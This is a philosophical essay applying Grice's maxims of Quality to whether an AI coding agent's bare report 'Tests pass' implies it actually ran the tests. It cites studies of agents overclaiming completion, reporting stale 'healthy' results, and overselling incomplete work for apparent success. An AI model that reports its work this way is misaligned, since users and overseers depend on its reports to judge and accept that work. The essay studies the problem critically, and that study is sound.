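# Grice's adequate-evidence maxim and what an AI agent's task report implies about checking

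## Grice's maxims and an agent's report that the work is done

Under the adequate-evidence maxim, a rule of conversation from the philosophy of language, speakers should not say things for which they lack adequate evidence. Paul Grice (1913–1988), a British philosopher who taught at Oxford and then at Berkeley, proposed it in lectures at Harvard in 1967 as one of several rules that people expect one another to follow when they talk. Philosophers and linguists still use his scheme to explain how a hearer understands more from a remark than its words strictly contain. The maxim now also applies to artificial intelligence (AI) agents, which carry out long pieces of work on a computer and close with a short message, often something like "Done. Tests pass." A person who reads that message may well suppose that the agent ran the tests, but some agents will write the same words without having run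 them.

### Coding agents, test suites and task reports

A coding agent is a program that writes and changes software for a user. It is built around a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. The user describes a job in ordinary language, and the model requests an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines, or running a command. Other software carries out the action and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step. When this loop ends, the agent writes the user a task report, a message describing what it did and what resulted.

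Much of the work consists of changing functions, the named pieces of a program that each do one job. Programmers check a function with tests, short programs that run it on an input and compare the result with an answer already known to be right. A project's collection of tests is its test suite. Running the whole suite is useful because a change that repairs one function can break another that depends on it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems for agents, also checks for this. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* explains that a solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests and breaks none of the others. A test result applies to the code as it stood during the run, so a single later edit can make it out of date.

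In the same guide, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines the transcript as the complete record of an attempt at a task, including the agent's tool calls, their results and its reasoning. A flight-booking agent may end its transcript with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Developers can check the transcript to see whether an agent ran the tests, but few seem to. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, describe interviews with 17 experienced developers, most of whom did not try to follow an agent's reasoning while it worked. One skipped the intermediate steps because "the only thing that matters is the end: what did you do?" Another had the agent run the tests and show the results, which were easier to review than the code. Several treated passing tests as a guarantee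 that the code was right, provided the tests were good. A developer who does this would decide whether to accept the work almost entirely on the words "tests pass." The sample is small, 12 of the 17 developers worked at one company, and their agents mostly did small tasks. One developer did read and approve every line.

Many users of coding agents look at more than the agent's report. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 of them for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 57% said that they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed, while 56% inspected diffs, which show the lines that have changed. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce. A diff doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests on its changes. A reviewer who reads the whole diff but not the transcript must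 therefore rely on the report for that fact, unless she runs the tests herself or has a service that runs them automatically. In the survey, 38% said that they relied on automated tests of some kind.

Some users seem to rely on the agent's word instead of testing the work themselves. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026), a study of how developers communicate with coding agents, found that in its sample the types of developer who most often asked the agent to verify its work also spent the fewest hours on their own tests. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a change in working practice that encourages this reliance. Users now hand over a task, do something else, and come back to a report, which is often the only account they read before accepting the work. A later agent that picks up the job may also have only the report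 to go on.

### The Cooperative Principle and its maxims

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that talk is usually a joint activity. People in conversation share some purpose, however loose, and at any point certain remarks would be out of place. He condensed this into the Cooperative Principle: a speaker should contribute what the accepted purpose or direction of the exchange requires at that stage. Under this principle he set four categories of more specific maxims, with names that echo Kant.

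Under Quantity, a speaker should give as much information as the purpose requires and no more, though Grice had doubts about the second half. Relation has a single maxim, "Be relevant." Under Manner, which concerns how things are put, a speaker should avoid obscurity and ambiguity, be brief, and be orderly. Quality has a general instruction, to try to make one's contribution true, and two maxims beneath it. The first is "Do not say what you believe to be false." The second, the adequate-evidence maxim, is "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence."

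A liar breaks Grice's first maxim of quality, which forbids saying what you believe to be false. Someone who sincerely asserts something on a hunch keeps that maxim but breaks the adequate-evidence maxim, even if the hunch turns out to be right. Grice thought the first maxim so important that he wondered whether it belonged in the list at all, since the other maxims seem to apply only once a speaker has satisfied it. He didn't say how much evidence is "adequate". The amount and kind of evidence a claim needs in a given situation is its evidential standard, and much of the disagreement about agents' reports is over what that standard should be.

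Grice compared talking with practical work. If you are helping me bake a cake and I need sugar, I do not expect you to hand me salt. This illustrates Quality, but mainly the part about truth. To illustrate the adequate-evidence maxim, suppose instead that you hand me an unlabelled jar of white powder. You believe it is sugar but have not tasted it, and it turns out to be sugar. If the cake comes out well, have you still let me down?

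Grice's "dull" answer to why hearers presume that speakers follow the maxims was that people do behave this way, having learned to as children. He also hoped to show that following the maxims is reasonable, but admitted he was unsure of succeeding. One of his comparisons, which bears on delegated work, is of a stranded motorist who has some expectation that a passer-by will offer help. Once the passer-by joins him under the bonnet, the expectation grows stronger and more specific, unless there are signs that the helper is an incompetent meddler. A user and a coding agent working on the same fault look much like the two people at the car, but whether software earns the same presumption is a separate question.

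### Violating, opting out, clashing, flouting

Grice listed four ways a speaker may fail to fulfil a maxim, including the following three. He may violate it "quietly and unostentatiously", in which case he will sometimes be "liable to mislead". He may opt out by making it plain that he will not cooperate as the maxim requires ("my lips are sealed"). He may also face a clash, where he cannot keep one maxim without breaking another, like the man who says a friend lives "somewhere in the South of France" because he does not know the town.

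A speaker may also flout a maxim by breaking it so openly that the hearer rules out any attempt to deceive and looks for another point. A teacher who recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and regular attendance flouts Quantity, and the reader gathers that the student is no good at philosophy. Examples of flouting the adequate-evidence maxim are harder to find. In Grice's example, a speaker says that another man's wife "is probably deceiving him this evening", in a tone that makes it obvious he has no evidence about this evening in particular. The hearer takes the speaker to mean that she tends to deceive her husband.

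An agent that writes "I changed the function but could not run the tests" handles a clash between maxims openly. The user wanted to know whether the repair works, but the agent lacked the evidence to say, so its message is less informative. If an agent writes only "Tests pass" without adequate evidence, the user cannot tell from the message that the evidence is missing. The agent has therefore violated the maxim quietly, rather than opting out of it or flouting it. Grice wrote that quiet violations are liable to mislead in some cases, but he did not specify which. To mislead someone here means to give them a false belief by what one says, implies or leaves out, whether or not one intends to.

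### Conversational implicature and cancellation

A hearer can pick up a false belief from a speaker who has said nothing false. Grice's account of how this happens starts from a narrow notion of what is said: the content that the words themselves fix when the speaker uses them literally. A conversational implicature is something more that the speaker conveys, which the hearer works out by assuming that the speaker is cooperating. Grice gave three conditions. A speaker who says one thing, *p*, implicates another, *q*, provided that

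- the hearer may presume that the speaker is observing the maxims, or at least the Cooperative Principle;
- the hearer has to suppose that the speaker thinks *q* in order to square the remark with that presumption;
- the speaker thinks that the hearer is able to see this.

His opening example illustrates the conditions. A and B are talking about a friend, C, who works in a bank. A asks how C is getting on. B replies that C seems to be doing quite well, that he likes his colleagues, and that "he hasn't been to prison yet". In the narrow sense, B has said only that C has not been to prison. But A can reason as follows.

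1. The remark about prison looks irrelevant to the question, and yet B shows no sign of having opted out of the conversation.
2. In these circumstances the remark is relevant after all if, and only if, B thinks that C is potentially dishonest.
3. B knows that A can work out step 2.
4. So B implicates that C is potentially dishonest.

Hearers seldom go through such steps, and Grice did not claim that they do. A hearer may grasp the point at once, but Grice required that an argument of this form be available for it to count as a conversational implicature. Some implicatures, like the one about C, depend on the particular occasion. Others usually come with a certain form of words. For example, someone who reports that X went into a house and found a tortoise inside the front door normally suggests that the house was not X's own.

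An implicature is not part of what the speaker said, so one can be true while the other is false. Suppose a man standing beside his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him, "There is a garage round the corner." Her remark would be irrelevant unless she thought the garage was open, or might be, and had petrol to sell, so she implicates as much. If the garage has shut down, what she said is still true, but the driver has walked there for nothing.

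The passer-by could have removed this implicature by adding, in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, "but I don't know whether it is open". Grice called this cancellation. A speaker can cancel an implicature with an explicit clause, or the setting can cancel it by making clear that the speaker is not cooperating in the usual way. A speaker cannot cancel what follows logically from her words. If she says that she owns two dogs, she contradicts herself by adding that she owns no animals. Cancellation therefore gives a rough way to distinguish what a speaker has implied from what she has said.

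### Four histories behind one report

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a faulty function. The agent edits the code and reports, "Done. Tests pass." The message contains no test output. The agent believes its report, and the whole suite would pass if anyone ran it on the finished code. There are four versions of what happened before the agent sent the message.

- **Case A.** The agent ran the full suite after its last edit.
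- **Case B.** The agent ran part of the suite, or ran it before the last edit.
- **Case C.** The agent ran nothing but read the code carefully.
- **Case D.** The agent ran nothing and relied on the word of a subagent, a second agent to which it had handed part of the work.

The user cannot tell from the bare report which of these cases she is in, so she has to infer it. Anthropic's *best practices* for Claude Code, its coding agent, include the advice to have the agent "show evidence rather than asserting success", for instance by giving the test output. A user who follows this advice will often learn which case she is in.

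The agent did a full run on the final code, the check a reader would naturally think of, only in case A. The other three reports are unchecked, though the agent may still have had evidence for them. In case B it had real results, but they covered too little or were out of date. Similarly, in one session that Yang and colleagues examined, an agent sent off a fix and reported a live service "deployed and healthy", but the healthy result belonged to an older version of the code. That report was wrong, whereas the one in case B happens to be true. In case C the evidence is the agent's own reading of the code, which may be strong evidence for a three-line function and very weak evidence for a tangled one. When Yang and colleagues labelled reports as faithful or unfaithful, they did not count the absence of a test as enough, by itself, to make a claim unfaithful.

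Case D depends on how subagents work. According to Anthropic's Claude Code documentation, a subagent's intermediate tool calls and results stay inside the subagent, and the main agent receives only the final message. The main agent may therefore receive the sentence "all tests pass" without any test output. The subagent may have run the suite, or it may have been in the same position as the agent in case C.

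Real failures tend to involve several faults at once. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". A user can object that this report was false without asking what evidence the agent had. If an agent lied, the user could object to the lie alone. Neither objection applies to the four cases, because nothing in the reports is false and the agent follows the first maxim of Quality throughout. None of the reports contains a contradicted claim, meaning one that the agent's own records show to be false. At most, a report contains an unsupported claim, meaning one that goes beyond what those records establish. So if the report in case C has a fault that the report in case A lacks, the difference must lie in the evidence.

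One such difference is that the agent's message is a much better guide to the state of the code in case A than in case C, even though the user reads the same true sentence in both. This is easy to miss because the code is sound in all four cases. In case A, if the repair had been broken in a way the suite could detect, the run would have shown it, and the agent would have had a failure to report. In case C, the agent could have misread the code and sent exactly the same message. The example deliberately leaves out how often agents that skip the check report something false, which would have to be measured.

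Two of its assumptions need explaining. "Believes" can mean only that the agent treats the claim as true in whatever it does next, and that nothing in its records suggests that it doubts the claim. "Tests pass" counts as true if the suite would pass. Some readers will take the phrase to mean that the tests were actually run. On that reading, it is false in case C, and true in case D only if the subagent ran the tests.

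If the user concludes that the agent ran the full suite on the finished code, she is right in case A and wrong in the other three. Whether she is entitled to that conclusion, and whether the agent has misled her if she draws it, depends on which of five views is right. The first is that a sincere report is an honest one, so an agent that believes its claim has been honest with the user in every case, however good or bad its work is. The second is that to assert anything is to claim adequate evidence for it, which would make the agent answerable for its grounds as well as its belief. The third is that only certain wordings and certain requests imply a check, so "tests pass" may imply one where "done" does not. The fourth is that purpose and stakes determine how much evidence is adequate, so a careful reading of the code might be enough for a throwaway script but far from enough for a payment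 system. The fifth and most sceptical is that users can't infer anything about checking from an AI system's report, because Grice's account depends on a presumption that the speaker is cooperative, and that presumption does not extend to AI systems.

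## The view that a sincere report is an honest one

Suppose the user in case C later reads the transcript, finds that the agent never ran a test, and complains that it deceived her. Someone defending the agent could answer that it told her what it believed, that its belief was true, and that honesty requires nothing more. On this view, if skipping the tests was poor work, she can call the agent careless but not dishonest.

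### Lying requires disbelief

Hardly any philosophers think you can lie by saying something you believe, though they disagree about much else in the definition of lying. On the traditional definition, which Pepp sets out in *Truth Serum, Liar Serum, and Some Problems about Saying what You Think is False*, a speaker lies to a hearer if and only if she says something to him, believes it to be false, and intends him to believe it because she said it.

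Fallis (2009), in *What is Lying?*, drops the intention to deceive. One of his examples is a student who has plagiarised and knows that the dean knows it. The dean punishes only students who confess, so the student denies everything. He doesn't expect to fool anyone, but he is plainly lying. Fallis replaces the intention with a condition taken from Grice. On his definition, you lie to someone if and only if

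- you state that *p* to them;
- you believe that you are speaking in a context where the norm "Do not make statements that you believe to be false" is in effect;
- you believe that *p* is false.

The norm is a slight rewording of Grice's first maxim of Quality. An actor who announces on stage that he is the Prince of Denmark is not lying, because he does not take the norm to be in effect. He would be lying if he said the same thing in earnest to impress a stranger at a party.

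In case C the agent believes that the tests pass, so its report is not a lie on either definition. Neither definition mentions grounds, so it makes no difference how weak the agent's were. It also doesn't matter that the code turned out to be sound. Fallis recalls a story by Sartre in which Pablo Ibbieta tries to mislead the authorities by telling them that a man is hiding in the cemetery. The man happens to be there, so Pablo's statement is true, but he still lied. Conversely, the agent would not have lied even if its repair had been broken.

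A sincere report may still be open to criticism. Marsili (2017), in *You don't say!*, defines lying as insincere assertion and adds that a sincere assertion can still be improper. Anyone who wants to defend the agent fully has to explain what was improper, if not the report.

### Belief as the only rule on assertion

A norm of assertion is the rule, if there is one, for what a speaker needs, such as knowledge or belief, to assert a claim properly. Some philosophers think she needs to know the claim, or at least have good reasons for it. According to the belief norm, she only has to believe it. Kent Bach, a philosopher of language whom Ball quotes in *Deriving the Norm of Assertion*, holds that "the only relevant rule on assertion is belief", because to assert something is essentially to express a belief. Bach also accepts that beliefs ought to amount to knowledge, but he treats this as a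 norm for believing, not for asserting.

Bach's division fits case C well, assuming that an AI system can assert things. If the agent formed its belief too easily, it did so while reading the code, before it wrote to the user. The report then expressed that belief accurately.

Ball rejects an argument by the philosopher Frank Hindriks that would make a fault in someone's beliefs also a fault towards the person she tells. Hindriks starts from a moral duty, in situations of normal trust, to say only what you believe. Since you also ought to believe only what you know, he concludes that you ought to say only what you know. Ball replies that the argument uses "ought" in two senses. The duty to be sincere concerns how you treat other people, while the duty to believe only what you know concerns how you manage your own mind, so the two do not combine into a duty towards the hearer.

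That helps the agent's defender, but Ball also suggests ways to repair the argument. One of them adds that a speaker intends her hearer to believe what she asserts, that she ought not to undermine his duty to believe only what he knows, and that he gets knowledge from her word only if she has it herself. Given these premises, a speaker who passes on a careless belief does fail her hearer. A user who accepts code because of a task report seems to rely on the agent in this way. She would then have a complaint about the report as well as the work, though still one of carelessness, not dishonesty.

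Oppy, in *Norms of Assertion*, defends the belief norm more radically. He denies that any norm forbids asserting something without sufficient warrant, so he rejects the adequate-evidence maxim as a rule of assertion. He argues that the purpose of assertion is to improve our beliefs. People have partial information and make many mistakes, so they put their beliefs forward for others to compare and criticise. This works only if they say what they really believe, but their beliefs need not be well supported. If my belief is badly supported, asserting it gives you the chance to tell me so.

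Oppy contrasts our world with an imaginary one in which people perfectly detect any fact they are exposed to, but are seldom exposed to the facts they need. In that world, the main function of assertion might well be to pass information from speaker to hearer, and belief would not be enough. A coding agent is not a perfect detector, but its task report is similar in that the agent had access to the test suite while the user was doing something else, and she wants a fact from it, not an opinion to debate. Oppy allows that special kinds of assertion, such as authoritative or carefully considered assertion, must meet stricter norms. One could therefore accept his general account of assertion and still expect more than belief from a task report.

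### How little support an assertion needs

The belief norm is even more lenient if belief requires little evidence, as Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue in *Assertion is Weak*. In one example, Liam thinks it 55% likely that John will bring Indian food for dinner. Asked what John will bring, he says, "He'll bring Indian", and nobody would find this odd. In another, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in a lottery and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. Asked who will win, a speaker can answer "It'll be Claire" although her chance is only one in four. They explain such cases as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "John will bring something" is more likely to be true than "He'll bring Indian" but much less useful.

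They also draw on how people ask for and challenge assertions. We usually ask "What do you think?" and hardly ever "What are you certain of?" If Liam says that John will bring Indian food, it is natural to reply "Are you sure?" and strange to reply "Do you think that?" This suggests that we already know from his assertion what he believes, but not how sure he is. If so, a user who reads "Tests pass" may conclude that the agent believes it, and she can ask if she wants to know more.

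One of their examples resembles a test suite. Ninety-eight people have accepted an invitation, and each has an independent 1% chance of not turning up. The probability that they all come is 0.99 to the power of 98, or about 37%, yet a host who is asked how many guests will be there can still properly say "Ninety-eight". Similarly, an agent that reads the code and is 99% sure of each of 98 independent tests should be only about 37% sure that the whole suite passes. Its best single answer to how many tests will pass is 98, just ahead of 97, but if someone asks whether the suite passes, its best answer is no, which has a 63% chance of being right.

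Mandelkern and Dorst's account is therefore stricter about "Tests pass" than the lottery case suggests. "It'll be Claire" is acceptable at a probability of one in four because the question has 1,501 possible answers and each of the others is far less likely. A yes-or-no question has only two answers, which are equally informative, so the speaker's answer should be more likely than not. In practice, tests are not independent, since one bug can break dozens of them. An agent that has read a short function carefully may be justified in far more than 50% confidence, so the report in case C could easily meet this standard.

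Mandelkern and Dorst call their position unorthodox, and they don't apply the lowest standard everywhere. A witness under oath should not just say whatever she thinks. If someone urgently needs to pay in a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, a speaker who isn't sure should answer "I think it's open" rather than "It's open".

On their account, 55% confidence can also be enough to assert "John will bring Indian", yet it sounds wrong to add "but I'm not certain that he will". To explain this, they tentatively propose that a speaker must act as if she were absolutely certain while making an assertion, though they admit that they don't know why such a norm would exist. If they are right, "Tests pass" sounds equally confident whether the agent has run the suite or only thinks that the tests will probably pass. An agent could therefore follow every norm they recognise and still leave the user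 unable to tell case A from case C.

### Honesty tests that compare a statement with a belief

Some tests of AI systems rest on the same idea of honesty. MASK, a benchmark by Ren and colleagues, measures a model's honesty separately from its accuracy. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) describes such benchmarks as eliciting a belief from a model and then pressuring the model to contradict it. A model is dishonest if its statement conflicts with its belief, and inaccurate if its belief conflicts with the facts. A model that believes a wrong date and repeats it under pressure is therefore honest but inaccurate. Without this separation, a model that knew more would look more honest simply because it made fewer errors.

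If testers treated the four histories in this way, they would ask the agent separately whether the tests pass, and it would say yes each time, as its report did. All four reports would count as honest. The testers would be comparing the statement only with the belief, not with the evidence for it, so they couldn't distinguish an agent that ran the test suite from one that didn't.

The comparison also misses anything the agent implied without stating. If the agent wrote "I ran the tests" and later admitted under questioning that it had not, the comparison would expose the conflict. If it wrote only "Tests pass," the comparison would miss the problem, because the agent never said it had run them. A test for lying doesn't need to catch such implications, but a high score on it is not evidence that the agent checks its work.

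### Misleading with and without intent

Jennifer Saul's book *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) examines the distinction between lying and misleading, which depends on Grice's notion of what is said. Unlike a liar, someone who only misleads may believe everything she says. An example adapted from Stokke's *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation* shows the difference. Louise asks Thelma, "Are you OK to drive?" and Thelma answers, "I haven't been drinking." Suppose this is true, but Thelma has just taken a strong sleeping pill. She has not lied, but her answer may lead Louise to get into the car.

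Under some definitions of lying, the agent in case C does not lie, but it may still have misled the user. Fallis accepts this. He writes that a false implicature can be as bad as a lie, both morally and in its effect on what people believe. He thinks the same of withholding something one is obliged to say.

People can mislead one another by accident. A colleague who hands you last year's timetable in good faith has misled you about the trains. In an earlier paper, which Stokke cites, Saul distinguished the implicature a speaker wants to convey from the one the audience infers, and either can occur without the other. A user may infer that the agent ran the tests even though the agent never meant to suggest it. The agent's defender may answer that Thelma means to mislead Louise, while the agent had no such plan. That is a good answer to a charge of deceit, but it doesn't much help a user decide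 whether to rely on the next report.

### Confidence, indifference and negligence

Some degrees of carelessness look worse than a mistake. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in *On Bullshit* that a liar has to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas a bullshitter wants to make some impression and doesn't care whether what he says is true. Because what a bullshitter says may happen to be right, Frankfurt's category can include true statements by speakers who don't disbelieve them, which makes it a possible description of case C.

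As the case stands, though, it looks more like ordinary confidence. The agent read the code carefully and presumably would have reported a fault if it had found one. It would be indifferent if it ended every job with "Tests pass", whatever it had read, because such reports tend to satisfy users. The two transcripts might look identical. One way to tell them apart is to plant an obvious bug and see whether the report changes. An agent that passed this test could still miss subtle faults that only a run would catch, so the test would not show that its confidence was justified.

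Indifference is a realistic possibility for agents. Smyth and colleagues cite Greenblatt's account of frontier agents that oversell incomplete work because they optimise for "apparent success" instead of real success or honesty.

In a footnote, Fallis suggests that one might define bullshit by taking his definition of lying and replacing the first maxim with the adequate-evidence maxim. You would be bullshitting if you said something for which you "(believe you) lack adequate evidence" while believing that the maxim was in effect. The brackets allow two definitions. If the speaker has to believe that her evidence is inadequate, an agent that thinks a careful reading is enough has done nothing wrong. If the evidence only has to be inadequate, the same agent is bullshitting whenever its reading was not enough. The second definition counts ordinary overconfidence as bullshit, which seems wrong,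 since an overconfident person may care a great deal about the truth. The first leaves room for an uncomfortable variant of case C, in which an agent sincerely believes that the tests pass but is hardly honest, because it reports that they pass while recognising that reading the code is not enough to report it.

*Truthful AI* (Evans et al., 2021) proposes a standard for AI systems that avoids questions about states of mind. It suggests that they should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are false statements that were unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. These fall between honest errors and lies. If the repair in case C had been broken, the report would have been a good candidate for a negligent falsehood, because a single command would have revealed the failure.

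But the repair works, so the report is true, and a true report cannot be a negligent falsehood. Two agents could glance at equally tangled functions and write the same sentence, and only the one whose report turned out false, by bad luck, would have broken the standard. A regulator might accept that, since false statements do most of the harm and are easier to prove than bad habits. But the user has to decide whether to rely on "Tests pass" before she knows whether it is true.

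### Two propositions in one report

The defence so far has dealt only with the claim that the tests pass. The user in case C also came to believe that the agent had checked by running them. The agent sincerely believed that the tests pass, and they did, but its transcript shows that the user's belief about the checking was false. The agent's sincerity about the result does not settle whether it misled her about the checking, any more than Thelma's sobriety settles whether she misled Louise about driving.

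The agent could have been sincere about both in cases B and D. In case D it may have supposed that the subagent ran the suite, and in case B it may have forgotten that it edited the code after the run. Those would be honest mistakes about checking. Case C is harder to excuse this way, because the agent ran nothing and its record contains no test output to misread.

Smyth and colleagues test agents on propositions of this second kind. They say an agent overclaims when its final response asserts an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts, for instance when it claims to have read a file it never opened. They can apply this definition without deciding what the agent intended or whether its work was good. An agent could sincerely and correctly report that a body of code was sound, and still overclaim by adding that it had read every file when it had not.

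Smyth and colleagues use "misleading" more narrowly than usual, for incomplete reviews in which the agent either claims complete coverage or fails to disclose the gap. A bare "Tests pass" is more like the undisclosed gap, since the agent in case C made no explicit claim to have run anything. However, Smyth and colleagues' prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, so an agent that kept quiet about a gap had left part of the request unanswered, whereas nobody asked the agent in case C for such a report.

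This difference lets the agent's defender reply that the second proposition matters only if the message conveyed it. A reader of "Tests pass" might come to believe that the agent had looked for security holes or considered three other designs, and the agent can't be responsible for every idea that occurs to her. On this reply, the reader herself supplied the claim about checking.

The reply rightly puts the burden on whoever claims that the report implied a check. That person does not have to prove an intention to deceive. On intention, Grice's general pattern for working out an implicature, which Stokke quotes, requires only that the speaker has done nothing to stop the hearer from thinking *q* and intends her to think it, "or is at least willing to allow" it. An agent that could have added "not run" but did not comes close to meeting that condition, if it makes sense to call an agent willing.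 The pattern also requires that the report would not have been cooperative unless the agent thought that it had run the tests, which is harder to show. If a careful reading is an acceptable basis for saying "Tests pass", the report was cooperative without a run, and there is no implicature.

The agent's sincerity cannot settle whether it conveyed that it had checked. In Stokke's original version of the example, Thelma has been drinking and doesn't realise that Louise knows. Louise doesn't believe Thelma's answer, but she still understands Thelma to be conveying that she is fit to drive. What a speaker conveys beyond the literal words can therefore be the same whether or not the speaker is truthful. To find out whether the agent conveyed that it had checked, one has to look at what it wrote and what the user had asked for, or show that anyone who asserts something thereby claims to have adequate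 evidence for it.

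## The view that every assertion claims adequate evidence

On this view, anyone who asserts something is responsible for having adequate evidence for it as well as for believing it. If that is right, the user in case C has a valid complaint even if the agent was sincere. She has to show only that the agent asserted something on grounds that were too weak, not that the words "tests pass" suggested a test run.

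### Commitment without implicature

Grice's remarks about belief give a reason to doubt that a speaker *implies* that she has evidence. In a passage from "Further Notes on Logic and Conversation" that Benton quotes in *Gricean Quality*, Grice denies that a person who says something thereby conversationally implicates that he believes it. A hearer who works out an implicature supposes something beyond the maxims themselves, for instance that the garage round the corner may be open. Supposing that a speaker believes what he says is just supposing that he is following the first maxim of Quality, and Grice did not count such trivial suppositions as implicatures.

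Grice thought that ordinary usage supported his view. A man who says that it is raining has expressed the belief that it is, or at least purported to, and nobody would naturally say that he had "suggested" or "indicated" that he believes it. Grice added that the man has "committed himself, in a certain way" to having the belief, although he has not said that he has it.

Cancellation supports Grice here. The passer-by could cancel what she implied about the garage, but a speaker can't cancel the suggestion that she believes what she asserts. "The cat is outside, though I don't believe that it is" sounds absurd. Gunlogson gives this example in *De-maxim-izing Quality* and notes that many linguists nevertheless treat the speaker's belief as an implicature. They then have to make it an exception to the rule that implicatures can be cancelled.

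Grice made this argument only about belief, but his reasoning seems to apply to the adequate-evidence maxim too. To suppose that a speaker has adequate evidence is just to suppose that she is following the second maxim. So when an agent reports "Tests pass", the reader presumes that it has adequate evidence, and the agent commits itself to having it, but the statement does not implicate that it does. Benton similarly extends Grice's point from belief to knowledge.

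An agent without adequate evidence therefore has to make a weaker statement, such as "I expect the tests to pass." It can't make the stronger assertion acceptable by adding "but I have no good reason to think so".

Gunlogson also points out that speakers can break the Quality maxims in secret, which is hard to do with the others. A hearer notices when a remark is irrelevant or long-winded, but only the speaker has direct access to her own beliefs and evidence. An agent's grounds are less private than a person's, because its transcript records what it did. But a user who reads only the report must, like an ordinary hearer, rely on the presumption that the agent followed the Quality maxims.

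### From adequate evidence to knowledge

Benton argues that evidence is adequate when it is enough for knowledge. He first points out that Grice's maxims, taken literally, don't require a speaker to believe what she says. Suppose an agent reports that a repair works when it has some evidence for this but hasn't decided whether it's true. The agent obeys the first maxim because it doesn't believe the claim to be false, and it obeys the second if its evidence counts as adequate. The maxims don't strictly require truth either, because Grice's general instruction is only to *try* to say something true.

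Benton finds this implausibly weak. He reads the maxims more generously, as asking a speaker to say something only if it is true, she believes it and she has adequate evidence for it. This is roughly justified true belief, which is close to knowledge but not the same. Someone who glances at a stopped clock when it happens to be right has a justified true belief about the time without knowing it. Benton suggests that "adequate" could mean adequate to put the speaker in a position to know, which would bring the maxims closer to requiring knowledge.

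Benton finds support in Grice's example of the man who says only that his friend lives "somewhere in the South of France". Grice explains that a more precise answer would break the adequate-evidence maxim, so the man implicates that he does not *know* which town it is. Benton thinks it would be strange for Grice to mention knowledge if the maxim required less. He admits that the example also fits weaker standards, since anyone without even moderately good evidence lacks knowledge too. A referee objected that Grice may have written "doesn't know" simply because it is shorter than "doesn't justifiably believe", and Benton replied that Grice chose his words with great care. That may be so, but one verb in one sentence is weak support for the view.

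Gunlogson's variation on the example is more useful for thinking about true reports. Bob knows only that Corinne lives somewhere in the south of France, but when Alice asks, he answers "In Cannes." The answer is relevant and as precise as Alice could want, but Gunlogson judges it uncooperative even if Corinne does live in Cannes. A true statement can therefore let the hearer down because the speaker lacks adequate evidence, which is what the user in case C wants to say. But Bob does worse than the agent, because he is guessing and doesn't believe his own answer, while the agent believes its report and has read the code.

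Benton's remaining evidence concerns yes-or-no questions. Someone who can't answer "Do the tests pass?" will often reply "I don't know", which doesn't seem irrelevant even though the question was about the tests, not her state of mind. In unpublished notes, Grice listed this reply as one that gives too little information. Benton argues that the reply makes sense only if a proper answer requires knowledge. If speakers were free to assert things they didn't know, not knowing would be no reason to withhold an answer. Gunlogson is less sure how to classify such replies, and asks why "I don't know" shouldn't count as a real breach of relevance, since it doesn't address the question.

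Following the philosopher John Turri, Benton adds that people treat "Do the tests pass?" and "Do you know whether the tests pass?" as the same request, but treat "Do you have good reason to think that the tests pass?" as a different one. This suggests that a plain yes needs more than good reasons. The pattern is better evidence than Grice's choice of verb, but politeness might partly explain it. "Do you know whether …?" may be a courteous way of asking the direct question, just as "Can you pass the salt?" is a courteous way of asking for the salt. Benton concedes that these patterns don't show that assertion always requires knowledge, so the standard may still vary with the situation, as Sanford Goldberg proposes.

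### Whether the rule about evidence depends on cooperation

Some philosophers deny that assertion has any rule of its own. Herman Cappelen, whom Benton quotes, compares saying things with kissing and driving. Different norms apply to these activities at different times, but no single set of norms makes them what they are. For Cappelen, Grice's maxims are norms of this kind, which derive from general principles of rational cooperation. Benton replies that the Quality maxims cannot depend on the Cooperative Principle in this way. In its final form his argument is:

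1. If the audience does not presume that the speaker respects the Quality maxims, the other maxims do not operate.
2. If the other maxims do not operate, the Cooperative Principle cannot operate.
3. So the Cooperative Principle cannot operate unless the audience presumes that the speaker respects the Quality maxims.

An ironic speaker who openly flouts a maxim still "respects" it in Benton's sense. To support step 1, Benton imagines a juror, Martin, who announces that the defendant was innocent. Jane asks what makes him think that. Martin says he doesn't believe it, then repeats that the man was innocent. His remarks may be brief, clear and on topic, but Jane can't use them.

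In his first version of step 1, Benton did not specify who had to make the presumption. He added the audience because of an example by Rachel McKinnon, in which a teacher tells her class that electrons behave according to the Bohr model because her pupils aren't ready for the more accurate theory that replaced it. She knows that her statement is false, yet the lesson works. Benton's explanation is that the *pupils* presume she is telling the truth.

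The Thelma and Louise example is harder to accommodate. In Stokke's original version, Louise knows that Thelma's answer is untrue but still understands what Thelma means to convey, because she takes the answer as relevant to her question. The maxim of Relation is therefore operating without the presumption it needs according to step 1. Stokke thinks Louise would draw the same inference even if Thelma were lying barefacedly and both women knew it. A defender of Grice might say that Thelma isn't cooperating, since she isn't trying to share truths. But Stokke points out a broader kind of cooperation, sharing a sense of where the conversation is going, that could explain Louise's inference.

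Stokke leaves the adequate-evidence maxim aside, but a similar case is easy to construct for it. You ask a colleague whether you can still get to Leeds tonight, and he says, "There's a train at nine." You know that he never looks at timetables. You understand him to mean yes, but you look up the trains yourself. Hearers can evidently understand what a speaker means without presuming that he has adequate evidence, but without that presumption they can hardly learn from his word that what he said is true. A user reads a task report to learn whether the code works, so she needs the presumption even if Benton is wrong about its role in working out implicatures.

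### The case for a knowledge norm

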